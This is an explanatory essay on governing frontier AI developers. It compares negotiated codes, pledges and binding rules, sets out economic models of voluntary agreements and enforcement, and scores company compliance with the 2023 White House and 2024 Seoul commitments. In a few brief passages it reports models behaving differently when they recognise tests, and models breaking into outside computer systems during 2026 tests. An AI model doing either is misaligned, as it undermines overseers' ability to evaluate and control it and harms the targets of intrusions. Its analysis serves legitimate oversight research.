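# Negotiated codes of conduct and binding rules for frontier AI developers

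## What the regulator does not know, and the instruments it can choose from

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could act outside their operators' control. A government that wants developers to manage these risks can negotiate commitments with them or write binding rules, which are legal duties that apply whether or not a firm agrees and carry a penalty for breach. Some arrangements mix the two: the law sets the duty and the penalty, while firms and others help write the details. Scholars of regulation call this co-regulation.

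Whether a regulator negotiates a code or imposes binding rules, it knows far less than a developer does about that developer's models, costs and conduct. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by about 100 experts that the British government commissioned, attributed this gap to the concentration of expertise in private companies. Because of the gap, a regulator may write a rule that requires the wrong thing, or accept a promise that the developer does not keep.

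### Four parts of the information gap

Most obviously, the regulator does not know what a model can do. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer already has before a training run begins: the computing power it expects to use, a description of the data, the capability level it expects, and whether that level is near one of its own danger thresholds. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Official testing helps only if the developer submits the model. Such testing is voluntary in Britain, and in 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the government's AI Security Institute before release. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* described this as a first for a major model.

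Developers also lack some of this information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use. An honest company could therefore give the regulator misleading test results without knowing it.

A regulator also does not know what a safety measure costs. One example is protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The research organisation RAND grades this security from level 1 to level 5. Belfield notes that level 5 would mean tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, and that companies may need help to reach it. A developer can estimate how much this would slow it down, but the regulator largely has to take its word, because companies often treat their cost structures as secrets.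 A firm that wants a weaker requirement also has an incentive to quote a high figure. Complaints about paperwork are easier to judge. Belfield argues that documenting a training run would cost a small fraction of the run itself, since the company already has the information.

The regulator also does not know how much effort a developer put into testing. Two developers can both truthfully report that they "red-teamed" a model, meaning that people attacked it in search of dangerous behaviour, after doing very different amounts of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. It adds that teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. From outside, the regulator cannot tell whether a clean result came from a rushed search or a thorough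 one. Belfield proposes that companies state in advance which teams will test a model, with what resources, and for how many weeks.

Finally, the authorities may not know that an incident has happened. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that some of the targets never noticed. When a target does not notice, the authorities may depend on the developer to tell them. The cause can be even harder to establish. The 2025 edition of the safety report observed that developers themselves struggle to interpret their models' decisions and often treat their operating procedures as commercially sensitive.

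### From pledge to licence

A government's instruments range roughly from those that leave a firm the most choice to those that leave it the least.

The loosest instrument is the voluntary pledge, a public promise that no statute requires and no AI-specific penalty backs. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) describes the pledge that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is also a voluntary pledge. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

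The next instrument is a code of practice backed by law, a written set of commitments that firms and others negotiate and that signatories may use to show they meet a legal duty. The European Union published such a code for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is optional, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Trend's *Brusel predstavil nové pravidlá pre AI*, a Slovak news report from that month, explained that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get.

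The next step is a law that requires a developer to write and follow its own safety framework, a document that says which risks the company tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a pathogen, the company restricts access or adds safeguards before it goes further. Companies began writing frameworks without any legal duty. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, counted new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. The frameworks vary in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens at a threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice.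 California has nonetheless built a statute around them. According to Tam's summary in *United States*, large developers there have had to publish a framework and report critical incidents since January 2026. Under this kind of law, the developer sets the thresholds, so the state does not have to.

The state makes that choice when it writes a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. A licence gives the state the most control, because the firm may not act until the regulator agrees. The United States requires this kind of approval for drugs and airliners. Sanger (2026) remarked in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it will help to create.

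Regulatory sandboxes stand beside this scale. In a sandbox a firm tests a product for a limited time under supervision, with guidance from the regulator and some relief from rules or penalties. The scheme can teach both sides something about the product, and it leaves open how strict the eventual rule should be. (Engineers use the same word for the sealed computing environment in which they test a model. When news reports describe AI agents "escaping the sandbox", they mean that one.)

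### Technique, outcome or management

A regulator can decide what to require separately from how binding to make it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes a technique, such as a particular training method. A performance-based rule prescribes an outcome, such as a limit on how often testers' prompts can get past a model's safeguards, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan, which means identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and usually keeping records.

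Each type of rule requires the regulator to know different things. To prescribe a technique, it has to know what works on current models and roughly what that costs, though checking compliance is fairly easy because the firm either used the technique or did not. To prescribe an outcome, it can ignore cost and effort, but it has to measure what the model does and hear about incidents. A management rule requires the least technical knowledge in advance, but the regulator then has to judge effort, the third part of the gap, because a firm can write an impressive plan and then do very little.

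Coglianese and Lazer turned this into a test based on how expensive it is for government to measure the outcome it cares about, and how similar the regulated firms are to one another and over time. Outcome rules are favoured when measurement is inexpensive, and prescribed techniques when the industry is uniform and stable. Where measurement is expensive and the industry is varied or changing, management-based rules have the strongest theoretical case, other things being equal.

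Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in that last group. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for fixed designs, and that the harmful outputs are often too numerous or ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. They allow exceptions: a regulator could reasonably require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. Their argument covers everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, however, and the point about variety seems weaker for frontier developers. Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of those, and they do broadly similar work. The speed of change and the difficulty of measurement still apply, and are probably reason enough to keep frontier AI in the group.

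Food safety regulation is one example of the management approach. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Plants need no advance approval for their plans, but inspectors may read the plans and records and take samples. Massachusetts took a lighter approach to toxic chemicals. Firms there must plan to use less of them, but they need not carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found fewer foodborne illnesses after rules like those for meat plants, and less toxic air pollution in states with laws that require firms to plan how to prevent pollution.

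Those results are encouraging, but they come from fields where researchers could count illnesses and measure emissions. There is no similar measure for a rare AI catastrophe that has not yet happened, so a regulator could supervise frontier developers' plans for years without learning whether they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is not even an established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

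### The case for negotiating first, and the case against

Supporters of negotiation first argue that developers know more than regulators. Schuett and colleagues write that developers employ many of the world's leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Good practice also changes quickly. One specific rule they imagine would require companies to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. By mid-2024, when they wrote, newer research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might do more to make it refuse dangerous requests. A law passed a year earlier could have required companies to keep using the older method.

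Wildeford also argues from history that a voluntary period is a trial that lets lawmakers learn which duties are workable. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. Voluntary practices can also have legal effects, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent look at what similar companies normally do. As a warning against legislating too early, he cites America's environmental review law, under which a full review sometimes takes more than four or five years and delays projects of all kinds, including clean energy.

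The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds a version of this position. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, it welcomed the 2026 accord because the accord stays flexible and lets developers choose auditors without a government licensing scheme. It also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said he would much rather have the companies define reasonable boundaries. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him and disagrees, citing the effects of two decades of self-regulation by digital platforms on privacy and market concentration.

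People who want binding rules first tend to begin their argument with competition. Wildeford, who presents the arguments for both sides, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. All developers gain if all of them are careful, but a company that cuts corners while its rivals are careful moves faster and spends less, so each feels pressure to cut corners. Companies sometimes go back on their promises. In 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and geopolitics.

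The information gap also weakens a promise after a firm signs it. If a regulator cannot tell how hard the firm tried, it cannot tell whether the firm kept the promise. This is a sound but limited argument against negotiated codes, because a statute without powers of inspection has the same weakness.

Firms also shape what they negotiate. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 pledges did not settle when a company should release a model's weights to the public, which the signatories disagreed about, or explain how red-team results would affect a decision to release. Legislation does not fully avoid this problem. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that AI companies lobbying for new rules are "moat digging", or raising barriers against smaller rivals.

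In 1911 a dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) expresses doubt that frontier AI can rely on learning from disasters in this way, since some of the possible harms are global or irreversible and would remove the feedback that made other industries safer.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has time for the slow route, which aviation had decades to take. The record since 2023 gives each side a little support. California turned a practice that companies had invented into law within a few years, much as Wildeford's account would predict. In Washington, however, the 2026 accord closely resembles the 2023 pledge. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, told Sanger that the people who drafted it never thought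 pledges alone would be enough, and that the federal government now needs to act again. Some AI companies agree, at least in Britain, where OpenAI has called for AI-specific rules.

Schuett and colleagues propose making broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, mandatory from the start. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deployment. Regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and more specific rules would replace the principles as good practice settled. Some requirements, such as which facts to report about a model, could be specific from the start.

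This proposal is more demanding than "start soft and harden later", because the duty binds from the first day and only the detail is added later. It also rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers are large enough to live with legal uncertainty. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions fails, and they note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and moved towards principles later.

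The assumption about judging practices looks the weakest. Assessing a safety case is surely easier than inventing the right rule, but a model that behaves differently when tested makes assessment harder too. The plan also needs a capable regulator. Sanger describes the American testing institute, founded under President Biden and since renamed, as a bit player compared with its British counterpart.

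The value of any arrangement on the scale depends largely on three things: what the developer promised, who could check and with what access, and what consequences the company faced for a breach. A breach is easy to notice when the promise is specific, such as giving an outside team eight weeks with a model before release, whereas a promise to test models thoroughly is so vague that it is almost impossible to break visibly. The checker might be a government agency, an auditor whom the company pays, or an industry's own self-regulatory body. The consequences might be fines, lost trust or a stricter law afterwards, but even a heavy fine deters very little when the chance of discovery is close to zero.

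## When a firm keeps a negotiated promise: threat, detection and penalty

A developer that signs a code agrees to spend money or lose time before any law requires it to. Economists who studied voluntary pollution agreements in the 1990s explained such commitments mainly by what a firm expects to happen if it refuses. Their models exclude precautions that pay for themselves, since a firm will take those without an agreement.

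### Why a firm signs

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli developed the basic model in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a firm an agreement, and if the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law. The firm accepts if the cost of the agreement is no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

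In a made-up case, the law would require one unit of safety effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square, so twice the effort costs four times as much. Obeying the law would cost the firm 1. The firm puts the chance of legislation at 50%, so refusing to negotiate has an expected cost of 0.5. Voluntary effort is 20% cheaper because the firm can choose its own methods, so an effort of *q* costs 0.8*q*². The firm will therefore accept any *q* for which 0.8*q*² is at most 0.5, which means any *q* up to √(0.5/0.8), or about 0.79.

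The agreement also benefits the regulator. Legislation has a 50% chance of producing one unit of effort, or half a unit on average, while the agreement could produce up to 0.79 units for certain. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) describes the possible agreements as a range from the least effort the regulator will accept to the most the firm will offer. Where the parties settle in that range depends on their bargaining power.

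If the chance of legislation drops to 20%, the most the firm will accept falls to 0.5, and at 5% it is 0.25. With no threat, the firm offers nothing beyond what it would have done anyway. An 80% chance is enough for the firm to accept the full unit. This fits the general result in Segerson and Miceli's working paper that a stronger threat usually raises the agreed effort and can raise it to the best level for society, though this is not guaranteed.

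Segerson and Miceli treated the chance of legislation as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, it depends on how hard the regulator works to gather evidence and persuade legislators. The regulator works less hard when the firm has already improved a little, because there is less left to gain. A firm can exploit this by making modest improvements before talks begin and then negotiating a softer agreement. In this model, these early improvements leave society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is legislation. They make no difference to welfare if the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not whether it passes. Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks before they had to, which doesn't prove they wanted to head off legislation, but the model gives a regulator some reason not to treat such documents as a substitute for its own preparations.

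The information gap weakens the bargain in two ways. A firm that would accept 0.79 can overstate its costs and claim that its limit is 0.6. And if officials don't know what a law should require, developers have little to fear from the threat of legislation.

### A threat against a whole industry

Legislation usually covers every firm in an industry, so each firm benefits when the others do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions if the firms don't make the cut themselves. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and keep $64.

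If both firms join the voluntary scheme, each cuts its pollution to 8 units and earns $96. But a firm that expects the other to join does better by staying out, because it keeps its $100 while the other cuts to 6 units and earns $84. The firm that joined stays in because it would earn only $64 under the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than if both firms had joined, because the last units of pollution are the most expensive to remove.

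The scheme is less reliable with a target of 12 units. A firm acting alone would have to cut to 2 units and would earn $36, the same as under the tax. It is therefore also stable for both firms to stay out, in which case the regulator has to impose the tax.

This example is probably too optimistic for AI. Emissions add up, so one firm's extra cuts can make up for another's inaction. But a developer that tests its own model twice as thoroughly does nothing to stop a careless rival's model from helping someone attack a power grid. Partial participation could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

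The least willing firm can also set the terms for everyone. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) modelled negotiations with several firms and found that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the result. One remedy is to hold each company individually responsible, as the EU's AI Act does, so that a company can't escape the consequences of not signing because others have signed.

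### Why it complies afterwards

The calculation above explains why a firm signs, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to keep its promise once legislators have turned to other issues. After signing, the firm compares what it would gain from a breach with what it expects to lose. If it cares only about money, it complies when the penalty multiplied by the detection probability (the chance that someone discovers and proves the breach) is greater than the gain.

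A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion has promised eight weeks of outside testing. By skipping the tests, it could release a model early and earn an extra $300 million. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, as in the AI Act, the developer risks losing $1.2 billion, and a 25% chance of detection makes the expected fine equal to the gain. If the fine is instead $1 million, California's ceiling for a single violation, the developer would come out $299 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, so no amount of inspection would deter it.

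The 25% figure also depends on the regulator imposing the maximum fine. If developers expected a tenth of that, or $120 million, the fine would again be too small to deter them at any detection rate. A regulator would also struggle to set the right penalty because only the developer has a good estimate of what an early release is worth.

Stricter promises can lead more firms to break them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992), a book about how states and firms can share the work of regulation, reports an argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard tightens, the cost of compliance rises steeply while the expected penalty stays about the same. Firms that comply perform better than before, but more firms choose to violate the standard and risk the penalty. Beyond some point, a tighter standard lowers the industry's overall performance unless detection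 or penalties increase with it.

Fines are only part of what a developer could lose. Suppose that discovery would also cost the imaginary developer $2 billion through lost customers, exclusion from a market and damages in court. Even with the $1 million fine, a detection probability of about 15% would then be enough to deter it from breaking its promise. Under a law with small fines, nearly all deterrence has to come from such losses, and each of them has a weakness as a deterrent.

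Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist that sells low-quality products when it deals with consumers once, but may build a good environmental reputation when it deals with them repeatedly. That result depends on what consumers are assumed to know, and a customer who never hears that a developer skipped its tests has no reason to leave. But there is some evidence that executives care about reputation beyond its effect on sales. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews at large companies that had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, but the executives still saw their own and their company's good name as priceless.

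Losing access to a market can cost a developer more than any fine, but that severity makes governments reluctant to ban a product that many people rely on. Liability normally requires a victim who can trace the harm to the developer, so a developer owes no damages for a breach that causes no harm, however reckless it was.

### Designs for a regulator that knows less

Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that expected penalties explain everything firms do. They cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. A regulator that treats every firm as dishonest wastes money on litigation and offends people who meant to comply.

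They propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the firm doesn't respond, can escalate in turn to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. It relents when the firm starts to cooperate. The political scientist John Scholz had reached a similar policy by treating regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a regulator does well if it cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes the cheating, and forgives a firm that returns to compliance.

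The intermediate steps are meant to make the threat believable. A regulator whose only power is to close a firm can seldom use it, and the firm knows this. A government that could only write a letter or ban a widely used AI model would be in that position. The steps also discourage stalling. A firm may find it cheaper to spend a year negotiating over compliance than to comply, unless penalties and inspections increase during the negotiations.

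Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed rules and automatic punishment. The prospect of moving up this pyramid plays the same role as the chance of legislation in Segerson and Miceli's model. It also gives an industry association a reason to discipline members who free-ride.

The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that almost never used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could take stations off the air. Braithwaite acknowledges in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data can't measure how well these agencies achieved their goals. An agency may leave its powers unused because firms obey it or because it has stopped trying to make them obey.

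A regulator also can't respond to cheating that it doesn't see. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is that a friendly inspector learns more. During nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia, at least one member of staff almost always gave the team a useful tip. Coal-mine safety managers sometimes took inspectors aside and showed them problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. Such tips depend on inspectors being on site, so a regulator that only reads a developer's documents will get few of them.

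*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposes a scheme that uses the firm's own knowledge more directly. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. The company also runs an independent compliance group, and government inspectors mostly check that the group is competent and tough. In the *Responsive Regulation* version, the head of the group must tell the regulator whenever management overrules it, and failing to do so is a crime.

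The argument for this is that insiders are better than government inspectors at finding violations. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. In another case, a quality manager suspected that laboratory staff were ignoring bad results, so he slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

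An AI developer's own staff could plant a known flaw in a model in the same way and see whether its testers found it. The difficulty comes earlier, when the regulator has to approve the rules, because a company that knows more than the regulator can propose rules that look demanding but cost it little. Ayres and Braithwaite would limit this with minimum standards in legislation, or with a target such as halving deaths in coal mines by a certain year, but frontier AI has no comparable count of deaths on which to base a target.

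A harsh default rule puts the burden of explanation on the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite adapt this idea from earlier work by Ayres and Robert Gertner on default rules, which apply unless the parties arrange something else. Most defaults suit the typical firm, but a regulator can choose one that firms will dislike and let them replace it only if they justify an alternative. The default might bar developers from releasing a frontier model without six months of outside testing, unless they show that a shorter programme would cover the same dangers. This gives a developer with good evidence a reason to share it, and if a large developer offers none, that suggests its evidence is weak.

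The regulator no longer has to find the relevant facts, but it still has to judge them. The developer will choose the evidence that helps its case, and the regulator may not know what is missing. Small firms may also keep a default that doesn't suit them because preparing an application costs too much. The government must also be willing to enforce the default, or developers will wait for it to back down.

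A regulator can offer firms a menu of obligations designed so that careful and careless firms choose different ones. Ayres and Braithwaite propose something close to this when they suggest that regulators could offer several sets of default rules. For example, a regulator might give developers two options for releasing a model. Under the testing option, the developer accepts a long period of outside tests that costs it $50 million. Under the inspection option, it releases the model at once but gives inspectors full access and pays $1 billion if they find a serious failure. A careful developer that expects a 2% chance of such a finding faces an expected cost of $20 million and chooses inspection, while a careless one that expects a 20% chance faces an expected cost of $200 million and chooses testing. The regulator can then tell from a developer's choice whether it is careful.

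Offering this choice identifies the careless developer only if the inspectors are good. If they find only one in five of the failures they should, the careless developer's expected cost under inspection drops to $40 million. Both developers then choose inspection, so their choices don't show which one is careless. A developer that doesn't know about its own model's flaws may also pick the wrong option in good faith.

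### Voluntary commitments in a race

These designs mostly concern a regulator and one firm, but frontier developers also watch each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to build a dominant product. In each round, a developer works safely or unsafely. Unsafe work costs less and is faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example. The winner's prize is far larger than anything earned along the way, but if the winner worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out its winnings. The simulations have a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

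At that speed, the developers as a group do better with safe work once the chance of disaster is above a third, but competition still pushes them towards unsafe work until the chance reaches about 78%. Some form of governance could help between those two figures. Punishing all unsafe work can reduce it in that range, but below a third it can also suppress risk-taking that benefits the group. A regulator that doesn't know the true risk can't tell which effect its penalties are having.

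In Han and colleagues' model, two competing developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that then works unsafely is slowed down as punishment. Either its rival imposes the penalty, which also slows the rival, or an outside institution does. A developer that openly refuses to commit isn't punished, but it gains little by refusing, because rivals that wanted a mutual commitment also work unsafely against it.

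Voluntary commitments backed by punishment of cheats did better than punishing everyone. When the risk was low, developers that took risks openly were the most successful. In the lower part of the problem zone, the most successful were those that committed and punished cheats. At higher risks, safe work was the dominant strategy even without commitments. However, when punishing a cheat was also a serious setback for the rival that did it, some developers survived by committing and then cheating. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments need enforcement to work.

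Two assumptions limit what this implies for frontier AI. In the model, a careless developer loses its winnings if there is a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. A one-in-three chance of disaster can therefore count as acceptable, but anyone outside the race would surely set the limit far lower.

The model also has no detection probability, so every breach of a mutual commitment is visible and can be punished. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, compared with 1 for a safe developer. By a rough calculation, if only a quarter of breaches were detected, the cheat would average 1.25 and still be ahead. Cheating would be slower on average only if more than half of breaches were detected, and a rival that sees only the finished AI model is unlikely to detect that many.

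## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

In 2023, AI companies made promises to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them and no one assigned to check that they were kept. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

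The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research harms such as bias, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

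Some of the commitments are fairly concrete. Red-teamers should pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the use of tools and a model's ability to copy itself. Protecting weights means limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. Other commitments are much broader, such as one to "protecting children".

The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the test for the September signatories to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The promises therefore applied even to companies well behind the frontier.

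Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the July announcement that some of the promises involved outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish evidence about their models. The White House presented the pledges as temporary. Their text calls them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

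### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they made by dividing up the eight commitments using the White House's words. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

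The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). No other company scored above 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
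| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the paper's score table gives Palantir full marks, but its text lists the company among those with none. Weight security ranks last in both sets. The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received those points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment.

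Red-teaming and information sharing matter most for catastrophic risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered every risk area in the White House text. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway.

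The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The scores support this. Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7%, about as low as any company in the September group. The other six July signatories, which averaged 74.4%, are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They were large AI developers with their own reasons to work on these problems.

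A score based on public disclosure can overstate or understate a company's compliance. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights scores the same as a company with none. Secrecy about weight security is partly reasonable, because a detailed description of the protection could help a thief. That reason hardly applies to rewards for outsiders who find flaws, since a secret reward scheme attracts no reports. The eight zeros on that commitment are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the zeros on security.

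A point can also be weak evidence of good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Readers also cannot tell from the scores what a company would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but might have done so anyway.

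The study's most useful finding for a regulator may be that the two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their decisions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. If two researchers with the same documents disagree in about a quarter of cases on whether a company has kept its word, a government would have trouble proving a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises suited to each company's role, and a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company did. Anthropic already had a web page listing its actions alongside its commitments, which made its claims easier to check, though they were still the company's own account.

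### Thresholds and a deadline at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific than the White House pledges about what a company would have to produce. Sixteen companies made the commitments to the British and South Korean governments at an AI summit. Nine had already signed those pledges, and the other seven included Mistral from France, xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China.

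According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company had chosen those thresholds, and describe what it would do when a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

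On paper, this Seoul commitment is much stronger than anything in the White House text, which did not link test results to release decisions. But the company sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the Seoul text contains no penalty. Governments contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", and signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they follow their frameworks.

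Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, so a failure to keep this part of the promise was almost certain to be noticed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline, the list showed that ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework, including a draft from xAI. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

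The deadline probably prompted some companies to act, since five of those ten released their first frameworks around the Paris summit. But the companies that missed it seem to have felt little pressure afterwards. Four more companies signed later, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six original signatories as lacking a full framework, along with the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour their commitment.

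The commitments also required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that ten companies, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

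*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a later and more detailed assessment, also gave low scores. It rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%.

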